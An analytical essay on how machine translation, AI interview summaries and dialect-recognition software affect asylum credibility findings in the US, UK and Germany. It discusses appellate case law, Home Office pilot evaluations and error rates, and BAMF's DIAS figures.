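A translation error is harder to answer than an invalid TOEIC result. The student knew what the accusation was, but a translation error enters the file as the applicant's own words. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) describes the best-known example. A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan said in her first interviews that she had been alone during a particular event. Her written statement seemed to place other people there with her, and an American judge rejected her asylum claim because of the difference. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator specialising in Afghan languages, reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

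Mirkhail is the only known source for this account. The article does not name the applicant, the court or the tool, and it quotes none of the documents. Later coverage has added no second witness. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* (2023) repeated the account, and PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* interviewed the article's reporter, Andrew Deck, and a colleague of Mirkhail's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* relies on the same article, calls the translation error alleged and lists the tool's developer as unknown. It also names US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the tool's user, although the article does not say who used it. The translators' own statement, Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, mentions a claim rejected "in the past year", which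 may be a different case or the same one loosely dated. Mirkhail had the right expertise and saw the documents, so the account deserves some weight, but the later pages are not separate support for it.

In 2023 Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, interviewed a Brazilian asylum applicant, under the pseudonym Carlos, and Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked on his case. Carlos, who could not read, dictated his asylum papers into a tablet in immigration detention in California, and an app translated them. Zuza found reversed sentences and the wrong names for his city and state in the form that went to the court. She believes his first attempts to get out of detention failed because of these errors, but the article quotes no decision that confirms this.

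Rest of World quoted Muhammed Yaseen, an Afghan translator, who expected at least 40% of asylum decisions to be incorrect "if we rely on machines". Context cited the head of Yaseen's organisation, who said a translator had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Both figures probably come from Yaseen, in which case a prediction about decisions became an estimate of past problems. Neither figure measures how often mistranslation causes a refusal.

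### How an accurate answer becomes a contradiction

Hardly anyone can catch the mistake, because the applicant cannot read the English and the official cannot read the Pashto. Garbled grammar might make a reader suspect the translation, but "We hid in the house" reads smoothly, so nothing in it suggests that the meaning is wrong. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of trust in machine translation, found that fluency errors affected users' trust much more than errors of meaning. The pilot is old, but newer systems that write more smoothly would make this problem worse unless their accuracy also improved.

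The error does no harm until someone compares the mistranslated statement with another one. In the Afghan case, the woman gave her accurate account in the interviews, before the mistranslated statement, but the order makes no difference. Each time she truthfully repeats that she was alone, she contradicts her file again, while an applicant who had memorised the English version would not.

The official then asks her to explain the difference. She never changed her story and doesn't know what the English text says, so she can only repeat her answer, which can look like evasion. Both accounts are recorded as hers, so officials blame her by default. In a 2026 blog post for the University of London's Refugee Law Initiative, Shehadeh describes the same problem with human interpreters in Britain, where the record contains only the interpreter's English and officials attribute any inconsistency to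 the applicant. That evidence is thin, since the author was a school student with four sources.

Inconsistency is still evidence when translations contain errors, but it should count for less, and the likelihood ratio shows how much less. Suppose that 10% of truthful applicants and 30% of untruthful ones contradict themselves on a detail like this. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.33, which lowers the probability that an applicant is truthful from 50% to 25%. Now suppose that translation errors also create a contradiction in 20% of files, whether or not the applicant is truthful. Contradictions will then appear in 28% of truthful files and 44% of untruthful ones. The ratio rises to 0.64, and the same contradiction lowers the probability only to 39%. An official who doesn't know about the translation errors will keep using 0.33. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured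 the real ones.

### The American rule on inconsistencies

In the United States, an inconsistency about a detail that isn't central to an asylum claim can contribute to its denial. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, hear asylum cases, and the Board of Immigration Appeals reviews their decisions. A federal appeals court can review the Board's decision, but it must accept a finding of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would have been compelled to find the opposite.

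The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets an immigration judge base a credibility finding on any inconsistency between an applicant's written and oral statements, or on any inaccuracy in them, whether or not it goes to "the heart of the applicant's claim". The judge must also consider the totality of the circumstances and all relevant factors. A mistranslation can make a statement inaccurate even when the applicant said nothing false.

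The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, used to be even harsher. It upheld an adverse credibility finding if the evidence supported any one of the immigration judge's reasons. This "single factor rule" dated from before 2005, when the supported reason had to concern the heart of the claim. Congress removed that condition, but the court continued to uphold findings based on a single supported reason.

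An immigration judge gave seven reasons for disbelieving Morshed Alam, a Bangladeshi asylum seeker, but accepted that he would otherwise have qualified for asylum. On appeal, the government defended only two of the seven, and a panel of the court upheld the refusal on one, because the court's rule allowed a single factor to be enough. Eleven judges then reconsidered that rule. Judge Thomas (2021), in *Morshed Alam v. Merrick Garland*, wrote for the court that it had been affirming conclusions that most immigration judges would not have reached on a single factor. The court overruled its earlier cases and held that no fixed number of inconsistencies is enough, or too few, to justify disbelief.

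Under the old rule, an applicant could refute six of the judge's reasons for disbelieving them and still lose on a seventh that came from an unnoticed mistranslation. *Alam* makes that less likely. But a mistranslation can still count against the applicant as one reason among several, and the totality of the circumstances includes anything else the judge doubted because of it.

Once a real inconsistency exists, a plausible explanation is not enough to secure relief under the Second Circuit rule that Judge Brown (2023) restated in *Malets v. Garland*. The applicant must show that a reasonable fact-finder would be compelled to believe the testimony. Someone who can say only that "the app may have got it wrong" will struggle to meet that standard.

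### Two appeals over translation

Two recent appeals show how the law would treat a machine translation error, though neither involved one as far as the rulings reveal. The order in *Sun* does not identify who or what translated the applicant's statement, and *Mbueno-Vita* concerned interpretation at a hearing, presumably by a person. But under the American rule, a mismatch has consequences whatever its origin, so one caused by an app would be treated the same way.

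Jie Sun, a Chinese Christian, told an immigration judge in New York when he had encountered Christianity, when he was baptised and when the police first detained him. All three dates differed from those in the English version of his written statement. The judge disbelieved him mainly because of these differences. On appeal, Sun submitted a corrected translation, but the Board rejected it because he had not established which version was accurate.

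The Second Circuit reversed that result in *Sun v. Garland* (2023), almost five years after the immigration judge's decision. Sun had written the dates in numerals, so judges who could not read Mandarin could see that the dates matched his testimony and that the first translation was wrong.

The mistranslation also damaged other evidence, because it led to confused questioning, which produced behaviour that looked suspicious. The immigration judge held it against Sun that he looked at the interpreter's notes, supposedly before answering questions about dates. But Sun looked at them only after the judge had wrongly told him that he had given three different dates for his baptism, when he had given one. The judge also counted his long pauses against him, and these too seem to have come during questions about dates.

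Numerals made Sun's case unusually easy to prove. They can also defeat a claim of mistranslation, and the court cited an earlier case in which it had rejected one because the affidavit gave the date in numerals. A judge who cannot read the original has no similar way to detect a changed pronoun.

Joao Mbueno-Vita, an Angolan opposition activist who had no lawyer at his hearings, won in August 2026 on different grounds. He testified that police had hit him with the back of a rifle as he tried to leave a bus after a rally. The injury was recorded at different points as being to his right leg, ankle, knee and foot. The immigration judge decided that these accounts could not all be true. He also found that Mbueno-Vita had left out of his application who hit him, had contradicted himself about whether he was lying face up or face down while soldiers walked on him, and had repeatedly failed to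 answer questions.

Judge Paez, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Mbueno-Vita v. Blanche* (2026), rejected all four reasons. An injured ankle, knee and foot are consistent with an injured leg, and people who have experienced violence often describe their injuries approximately. The 2005 Act allows a judge to consider details that do not go to the heart of the claim, but an "utterly trivial" inconsistency cannot justify disbelieving the applicant. The application had in fact mentioned the police in the same sentence as the injury.

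The transcript showed that Mbueno-Vita often did not understand the questions he left unanswered. When he tried to describe the rifle, the government's lawyer asked whether he meant a bow and arrow, and he replied that he did not know what those words meant. Paez did not identify a particular mistranslated word. Because the record showed so much confusion, it was enough that mistranslation might have caused the inconsistencies. The court ordered the agency to accept his testimony as credible when it reconsidered the claim, whereas Sun won only a new assessment of his credibility.

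This reasoning would help less with a translation app. Appeal judges can see from the transcript that a hearing was confused, but a machine-translated statement may be fluent throughout, with nothing in the English to suggest that "we" should be "I".

A decision from a month earlier is more like the Afghan case. In the Ninth Circuit's *Perez-Ramos v. Blanche* (2026), a Guatemalan woman who spoke only Mam, a Mayan language, testified through two interpreters, one between English and Spanish and another between Spanish and Mam. In her written declaration, she said attackers had threatened to kill her and her son, but at the hearing she first mentioned only herself. She also said in the declaration that they had poured boiling water on her son's "leg", but the hearing record has "foot". The court thought the second difference might be a mistranslation and considered both too minor to matter.

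The Board had photographs and a clinic report showing a burn on the boy's lower leg, but it discounted them because his mother had been inconsistent about the date of the clinic visit. Doubt about the date had no bearing on where the burn was, but it contaminated the Board's view of this evidence. The Board also dismissed a police report because one sentence said that the men attacked without a word, though the next sentence recorded their threat to kill her and her son. *Mbueno-Vita* sets a precedent, but *Perez-Ramos* and *Sun* do not.

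### Would the decision stand without the error?

An appeal court that finds a mistake still has to decide whether it mattered. In *Sun*, the Second Circuit asked whether it could "confidently predict" that the immigration judge would have reached the same conclusion without the mistakes. The only reason unaffected by them was Sun's occasional lack of eye contact. The court could not tell whether the judge would have disbelieved him for that alone, so it sent the case back.

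*Malets* sets out the test more fully. Yevhenii Malets, a Ukrainian, testified in Russian through an interpreter who did not speak Ukrainian and could not translate some of the military terms. The immigration judge counted a discrepancy about his military rank against him. Brown found that three of the judge's five concerns misstated the record and the other two were oversimplified. After errors like these, the court upholds a refusal only if the agency gave a separate and sufficient reason that the wrong finding did not affect, or if the applicant's statements conflict so badly that no explanation could have helped. Even if the appeal judges themselves find the remaining evidence sufficient, they must send the case back unless doing so would be futile.

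The Ninth Circuit has taken a similar position since *Alam*. According to a summary on Mondaq, the court rejected most of the immigration judge's reasons in *Kumar v. Garland* (2021) and told the Board to reconsider whether the rest were enough. It acknowledged that a finding can sometimes stand even when some of its grounds fail.

A court applying this test can detect contamination if the record shows the connection. In *Sun*, the pauses looked like an independent reason for disbelief until the court noticed that they occurred during questions about dates. The eye contact is harder to assess. The immigration judge might have noticed it anyway, or he might have noticed it because he already thought Sun was lying. We can't tell which from his written reasons, and he might not know himself.

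"Without the error" can also mean two things. A court can cross the bad finding out of the completed decision and see what is left, or it can imagine that the finding had never entered the file. In the earlier dialect example, a court that crossed out the program's result would see four other items that the official had already downgraded to neutral, and could confidently predict another refusal. Yet the same official would have believed the applicant if the program had never produced its result. The wording of the test fits the second meaning better, but the court has only the completed decision to work from.

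The test helps applicants when the court is in doubt, because the court must then send the case back even if nobody has proved that the error contaminated other findings. This protection is weakest when the error has done the most damage. If a mistranslated sentence led the official to doubt the medical report, the relatives' letters and the applicant's manner, the decision will contain several more reasons, which may look independent. Psychologists call this re-rating of evidence to fit a conclusion a coherence shift, and its strength has to be measured by experiment. The additional reasons make it easier for the court to predict confidently that the outcome would have been the same without the error. The test therefore seems good at catching an isolated error but unreliable for one that spread.

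In April 2026, Canada's Federal Court took a broader approach in *Adem v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (Sadrehashemi, 2026), which reviewed the refusal of an Ethiopian man's claim. The refugee board had declared most of his documents fraudulent. Someone had inserted a handwritten "e" into a translator's name on a business licence, so the board gave the translator's certificate no weight and then decided that it could not rely on any translation done in Ethiopia. Judge Sadrehashemi found no logic in this. She sent the case back because the credibility findings were interconnected and several important ones were unreasonable.

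She did not try to predict what the board would have done without each mistake. She also ordered a different member to decide the case, which matters because the original member has already reassessed the evidence. The *Sun* order does not require a different member. A new member can still pick up the old doubts from the file. Having someone decide the case with and without the disputed finding would test that finding's influence more directly.

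### A witness letter translated with ChatGPT

In *Sun* and *Mbueno-Vita* the judges at least knew they were dealing with a translation. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) reports a British case in which a judge discovered by accident that a machine had done the translation. An Egyptian asylum seeker had appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears such appeals before the Upper Tribunal does. A witness known as YR supplied a letter confirming that the man belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. When asked how he had drafted it, YR said he had written it with someone's help and his daughter had translated it.

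Judge Williams then noticed a strange sentence at the end of the letter. It was a chatbot's offer to adapt the letter into a formal affidavit or more neutral wording. YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge said the appellant's solicitors should have spotted the sentence before filing the letter.

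The decision of 5 October 2026 does not establish that such translations are reliable. Nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because of ChatGPT, given that a person had been involved, so the tribunal had no dispute to resolve. The Home Office's representative argued instead that YR's account of the appellant's activities went further than the appellant's own. A translation that exaggerated the Arabic could produce that difference. The passages Lee quotes do not suggest that this happened, and the daughter's comparison was a safeguard if she did it carefully. But without the leftover sentence, the judge would have had no reason to ask about the translation.

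### How accurate the translations are

The best recent tests on asylum-related text come from a Belgian project that sends notices to residents of reception centres. *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context* (Moerman, Tezcan and Macken, 2026) compares machine translations of 100 English messages into 14 languages with professional translations. The table gives some of the ChrF scores, which measure how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Identical texts score 100. ModernMT is a commercial translation system, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from 2025. Both could draw on a small stock of earlier translations.

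| Translation from English into | ModernMT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| German | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Arabic | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| Pashto | 66.8 | 62.5 |
| Somali | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Farsi | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Tigrinya | 34.3 | 43.0 |

Pashto scores surprisingly well here, though differences in script and grammar make it risky to compare scores between languages. Human judgment was less favourable. In *MaTIAS*, De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues (2026) had one expert per language assess 40 real messages from the project in March 2026. The Pashto messages were too formal and far from the spoken language. The Persian, Arabic and Somali messages were acceptable but sometimes took effort to understand, and the Tigrinya ones often lost the main point.

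An average score is a poor guide to how well an asylum statement has been translated. Changing "I" to "we" alters a few characters and barely moves the ChrF score, but it can lose the applicant the case. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) examined Arabic tweets about depression and suicide and found that commonly used quality measures did not penalise fluent mistranslations in proportion to their severity.

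The Belgian tests also translated short notices, about things like appointments and bicycles in corridors, from English into the applicants' languages, whereas asylum statements are translated the other way. They did not cover Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, and results for Farsi may not carry over to it. Yaseen told Rest of World that the tools he had tried could not translate some Dari words for relatives, or some military ranks, which can matter to former soldiers who fought alongside American forces. That is one translator's experience from 2023, and there seems to be no published test of current systems on Afghan asylum statements.

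Evidence from related tasks also points to large differences between languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professional translation of hospital instructions. The AI was no worse in some respects for Spanish, but consistently worse for Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes 655 evaluations of three models' answers to questions refugees might ask. Accuracy fell furthest below English in Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. The report tested answers rather than translations, and the group campaigns for human translators. Its results also suggest that automatic checks may miss problems, since human linguists flagged issues of tone and empathy in 241 cases and an AI judge flagged 159.

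Dictation adds another source of error. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) measured word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. One openly available model had an error rate of 44.0% on one set of Pashto recordings and 39.7% on another. If a Pashto speaker dictated an asylum statement into an app built on that model, as Carlos dictated his in Portuguese, the translation would start from a text that already contained many mistakes.

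## AI summaries of asylum interviews in Britain

A mistake in a summary should be easier to catch than a mistake in a translation, because anyone can find it by comparing the summary with the English transcript, which is still in the file. But the summary is meant to save people time with the transcript, so they may never compare the two.

The Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. Asylum Policy Search, which all of them have had since July 2025, answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in applicants' countries. Asylum Case Summarisation, which went live on 27 April 2026, condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview into a short document. Both run on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report on a six-month investigation. The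 group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but the report's figures come mostly from ministers' answers and freedom of information replies.

Both tools generate new text. Johari (2026), on the Refugee Law Initiative blog, contrasts them with retrieval tools, which show the reader existing passages. The policy tool also condenses country notes that are already summaries, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out.

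### From the interview to the decision letter

Suppose an applicant says early in her interview that soldiers arrested her in June. Later she mentions an arrest in August. The interviewer asks about the difference, and she explains that the soldiers came twice and that in June they let her go the same day. The transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, includes all of this. An interpreter or typist could already have made a mistake, but she and her lawyer can obtain the recording and the transcript and ask for corrections.

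The program then writes in its summary, "She gave June and August as the dates of her arrest." This is accurate, but without the explanation the two dates look like a contradiction.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion written by three barristers in March 2026, lists mistakes that language models can make. They sometimes invent facts. They can also neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge which details matter, misread ambiguous words, miss what a speaker only implies, and do worse with cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. The barristers take this list from research on language models in general. Nobody has published a test of how often the Home Office's tool makes each kind of mistake.

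The caseworker has the best chance of noticing the missing explanation, especially if the same person conducted the interview. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) includes a July 2025 survey by the borders inspector, in which 73% of 252 caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, where one person normally does both. But the interviewer may forget the explanation or leave before the decision, and a colleague who takes over the case has only the file. In the year or so from April 2024, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%. The average wait between interview and decision has also grown by 29% since April 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

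The summary has no references showing where in the transcript each statement comes from, so a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search the transcript for its source. If the summary omits something the applicant said, nothing in it prompts the caseworker to search.

The error can now affect the answers the caseworker gets from the second tool, which covers policy. If the caseworker has decided that the August arrest probably never happened, they may ask about the risk to people whom the authorities have never detained for long. A correct answer to that question could still be wrong about the applicant's risk.

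Finally, the caseworker writes a refusal letter that says the applicant gave two dates and did not explain why. This is the first document in which she could see the summary's effect. On appeal, she can point to the page of the transcript with her explanation, but she will probably think the caseworker ignored it, because nobody has told her that a program left it out.

A summary can also err in the applicant's favour by obscuring a real contradiction. The applicant then has no reason to complain, so the error is even less likely to be discovered.

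### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a separate pilot for each tool. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. Some caseworkers used the tool and others did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
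| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

Technical specialists checked each interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without the tool. Even after this check, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries (probably six people, since the published percentages all fit the 26 survey replies). Only 42% thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information. A second survey drew six replies, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis.

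Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries lacked source references. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple. The policy tool does seem to provide references, although the barristers had assumed that it worked like the summary tool. Its users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Among its survey respondents, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5%, about two people, were not.

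The Home Office also reported that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. Similar proportions passed, and no reviewer blamed the summary tool for a failure. Caseworkers who were interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, though people can't always tell what has influenced them.

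This result does not establish that the summaries are safe to use. In the pilot, specialists checked the summaries before caseworkers received them and removed those most likely to cause a bad decision. Caseworkers now use the tool without that full human check.

The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The reviewers scored only a sample of the 429 cases logged for the summary tool, and the Home Office does not give the sample's size. Even if they had scored all 429 and about half had passed, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups. If the faulty 9% had stayed in and one in three of them had led to a bad decision, the failure rate would have risen by 3 points, far too little for this pilot to detect.

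Calibre's scores are uncertain. For the year to October 2025, the Home Office calculated that 62% of asylum decisions were satisfactory. Tuckett's inspectors got 54% for the same period and could not reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers rechecked the quality checkers' work on decisions, they rated only 38% of it satisfactory. The barristers argue that the Home Office should have tested directly whether the summaries kept the facts that matter to the claim. That test would need fewer cases, because an evaluator could compare each summary with its transcript instead of waiting for an omission to change a decision.

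### Error rates since the rollout

On 10 April 2026, before the summary tool went live, an MP asked for the error rates of the asylum tools. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, gave only the pilot figures in *Asylum*, a written answer of 20 April. Later figures came out through freedom of information requests.

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. The other 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Open Rights Group divides those 30 by the full 203 to get a second failure rate of 15%. If the second review corrects the first, 15% is the better estimate.

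Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the reviewers applied different tests. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Illingworth quotes a freedom of information reply from September in which the Home Office explained the new test. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for low relevance alone.

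A reviewer might call a summary useless because it omits the central part of the claim, so serious omissions may still count indirectly. But the hypothetical summary with the two arrest dates would probably pass, because it matches the transcript and a caseworker could learn from it what the case is about. The live failure rate could therefore understate the frequency of the errors that most harm an applicant's credibility.

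Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The figure is a rough estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, but the tool was in use for only four days in April. Excluding the rest of that month, the share is closer to 0.4%, and it would be higher if some of those cases had no new summary.

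The accuracy of the estimated error rate depends on how many summaries the specialists checked and how they picked them, and much less on the exact share checked. If they chose the 203 at random, the first-stage failure rate for all summaries is probably between 17% and 28%. The Home Office has not said whether they did. Managers can detect a problem from a sample of this size, but the check does not protect applicants whose summaries were left out.

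Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Caseworkers either rarely notice the faults that specialists find or rarely report them. The policy tool now gets less checking. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over.

### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

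The Home Office's main answer to these figures is that a caseworker makes every decision and must read the evidence. Norris (2026), in a second answer titled *Asylum*, told MPs on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every supporting document. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October that the tools "cannot be used in isolation".

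Critics find this hard to reconcile with the time saved. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. The barristers also suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries, because checking each one against the full record would use up the time it saved.

Caseworkers in the pilot still read the transcripts when they used the tool. It saved them 23 minutes, or 32% of the reviewing time, so they spent about 49 minutes on a transcript with it and about 72 without it. They may have read faster because they already knew the outline, which would be harmless. Or they may have skipped parts that the summary made seem unimportant, and so missed the facts it had left out. The pilot relied on caseworkers' own logs, which are not enough to tell which happened.

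Working conditions make skipping more likely. In the inspector's survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for either. The survey cannot show how caseworkers use the interview summaries now, because only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had tried the tool by then.

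Caseworkers have a duty to read the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen (2026) write in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for MPs, that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker could therefore form an impression from the summary, read all 50 pages with that impression in mind, and still comply fully with the instructions.

### Mibanga and the order of evidence

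English law already has a rule against forming a view of the applicant too early. In Mibanga, a 2005 case about a Congolese asylum seeker, the first judge decided that the man's account was not credible before turning to the expert evidence, which included a medical report on his scars, and so gave the report no real weight. The Court of Appeal held that this was an error of law. A judge must consider all the relevant evidence before reaching a conclusion on credibility, and may not disbelieve the applicant first and then ask whether expert evidence changes that conclusion. Judging in that order is the "reading down" from the earlier odds example.

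Later tribunal decisions have warned against treating Mibanga as a rule about the order in which a judge reads the evidence, since every judge has to start somewhere. The judge must keep an open mind until the end. By that standard, a caseworker who reads an AI summary first for an overview does nothing wrong.

The summary is risky because it covers only the interview, not the doctor's report, the relatives' letters or the membership card. A caseworker who starts with it reads the applicant's account without the supporting evidence, as the judge in Mibanga did. The caseworker is also further from the evidence than that judge, who had at least considered the man's own account rather than a program's summary. If the program has left out the explanation for the two arrest dates, the caseworker may already doubt that any arrest took place before reading the medical report.

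Mibanga concerns judges, but much the same principle applies to caseworkers through the Home Office's instruction to consider evidence in the round and the Karanakaran duty to give everything relevant its due weight. The principle is harder to enforce with caseworkers. An appeal court found the error in Mibanga because it showed in the judge's written reasons, but a caseworker can make up their mind from the summary and still write a letter that discusses the medical report in the proper place, without mentioning the summary.

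An appeal gives some protection because the First-tier Tribunal judge makes fresh findings on all the evidence. But the refusal letter still sets out the points the applicant has to answer, and the main one may stem from something the program left out of the interview summary.

The barristers suggest a tool that would avoid much of this by indexing the transcript instead of summarising it. It could, for example, list the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture, directing the caseworker to the applicant's own words. The index could not misstate what the applicant said, though it could still miss a relevant paragraph.

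### Whether applicants may see the summary

Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not show them the summary. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office also does not specifically tell them it uses AI. If the hypothetical applicant had seen the summary, she would have spotted the missing explanation at once. She is the only person who has both the knowledge to notice it and a strong reason to look.

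The barristers conclude that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it uses AI and how, and to give them the output. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, their argument is strongest for the interview summary, because it restates sensitive things that applicants said themselves and can easily correct. They add that withholding an inaccurate summary would breach data protection law, and that a caseworker who relied on one and neglected the transcript might overlook evidence the law requires them to consider. The barristers wrote their opinion for a campaign group, using public information, and it is not a court ruling.

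The Home Office could reply that a summary is a working note. Applicants do not ordinarily see a caseworker's notes, and the transcript, which they can correct, remains the evidence. This is a good answer if caseworkers decide from the transcript. If they decide from the summary, the applicant's corrections to the transcript will have little effect on the decision.

A court could settle the point. When Open Rights Group published the opinion, it said in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* that the opinion opened the way to legal challenges by applicants. An applicant who brought one would have to show that a document they had never seen contained an error, and that the error affected the decision.

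An inspector with access to the summaries, transcripts and letters together would have an easier time. The inspectorate's June 2026 report found that the policy tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied", but its fieldwork ended before the summary tool went live. In October, WIRED reported that the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while choosing its topics for 2027. The inspectorate said it could not confirm any topics until it publishes its annual priorities.

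## Dialect, face and age recognition as evidence of who someone is

A wrong finding about identity can make a person's whole account look invented, whereas a faulty interview summary usually damages one part of it. Someone who never lived in a country was probably not persecuted there, so doubting the whole account is reasonable if the finding is right. It therefore matters a great deal how often such findings are wrong and whether the person can find out how officials reached them.

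### Dialect recognition in Germany

The German asylum office (BAMF) has used dialect recognition software called DIAS since 2017. Applicants over 14 who have no identity papers, or suspicious ones, describe a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of languages and dialects and returns probabilities. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) gives the example of a speaker rated 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. These percentages refer to dialects, not countries, so staff have to consider where people speak each one. A Levantine result, for example, fits Syrian and Lebanese applicants equally well.

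BAMF publishes recognition rates and maintains that it has no "error rate". The table gives the figures from *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's August 2022 answer to questions from MPs.

| Language | Recognised correctly | Training recordings | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (five dialect groups) | about 85% | 13,441 | In use |
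| Persian | 73.07%, jointly with Dari | 1,759 | In use |
| Dari | 73.07%, jointly with Persian | 614 | In use |
| Pashto | 77.7% | 5,404 | Dropped in April 2023 |

The MPs had asked for error rates for each dialect, but the government gave a single average for Arabic. Other figures in the same answer suggest that accuracy varies widely between dialects. In the first half of 2022, the software's results failed to support the stated origin of 3% of Moroccans, 29% of Syrians, 71% of Sudanese and 72% of Yemenis who applied without a passport. Some applicants do give a false origin, so these are not error rates. But if the software misjudged 15% of truthful Moroccans, their figure could hardly be as low as 3%. It probably does better than average on Moroccans and worse on at least one other group. It has no separate model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, which may explain part of those results.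 Small sample sizes may also have affected them, since the Yemeni figure was only 9% the year before.

People who said they were Syrian accounted for about half of all the tests in 2021, and 31% of their results did not support that claim. If the software misjudged 15% of the real Syrians and correctly identified 85% of those who were not Syrian, about 38% of the unsupportive results would have belonged to real Syrians. The 15% and 85% are assumptions, and nobody has published the figures needed to replace them.

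### A result with no evidential value

The result goes into the applicant's file before the main interview, and the interviewer asks about any conflict with what the applicant has said. The German government described the result as a pointer that has no evidential value ("keinen Beweischarakter") and can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin.

That limits what an official may write in a decision, but the result can still affect the interview. An interviewer who expects the claimed origin to be false may ask harder questions about street names and local food, and the applicant's answers do have evidential value. A refusal could then rest entirely on those answers without mentioning the software, even though the interview would have been easier if the program had recognised the dialect.

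No linguist rechecks the software's results, according to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to an information request. The office can send a new recording of about 30 minutes to an outside language expert, which is a good safeguard against a poor first recording. But it does this only in exceptional cases, and only if doubts about origin remain after the interview. An interviewer who has already decided that the applicant is lying may have no such doubts.

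In the same reply, BAMF refused to release its data protection assessment of the software, arguing that applicants could use the details to practise a more favourable accent. That is a reasonable argument for withholding details of how the classifier works, but a weaker one for withholding error rates by dialect, which applicants could not use to practise an accent.

Germany was still using the software in June 2026. No other country was, although several had taken part in a pilot project on language analysis. BAMF dropped Pashto nine months after introducing it. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* had quoted the linguist Mark Liberman calling the prospects for Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". BAMF last checked its training data properly in 2023 and has bought no more since. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software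 in 2024, but the results remain unpublished.

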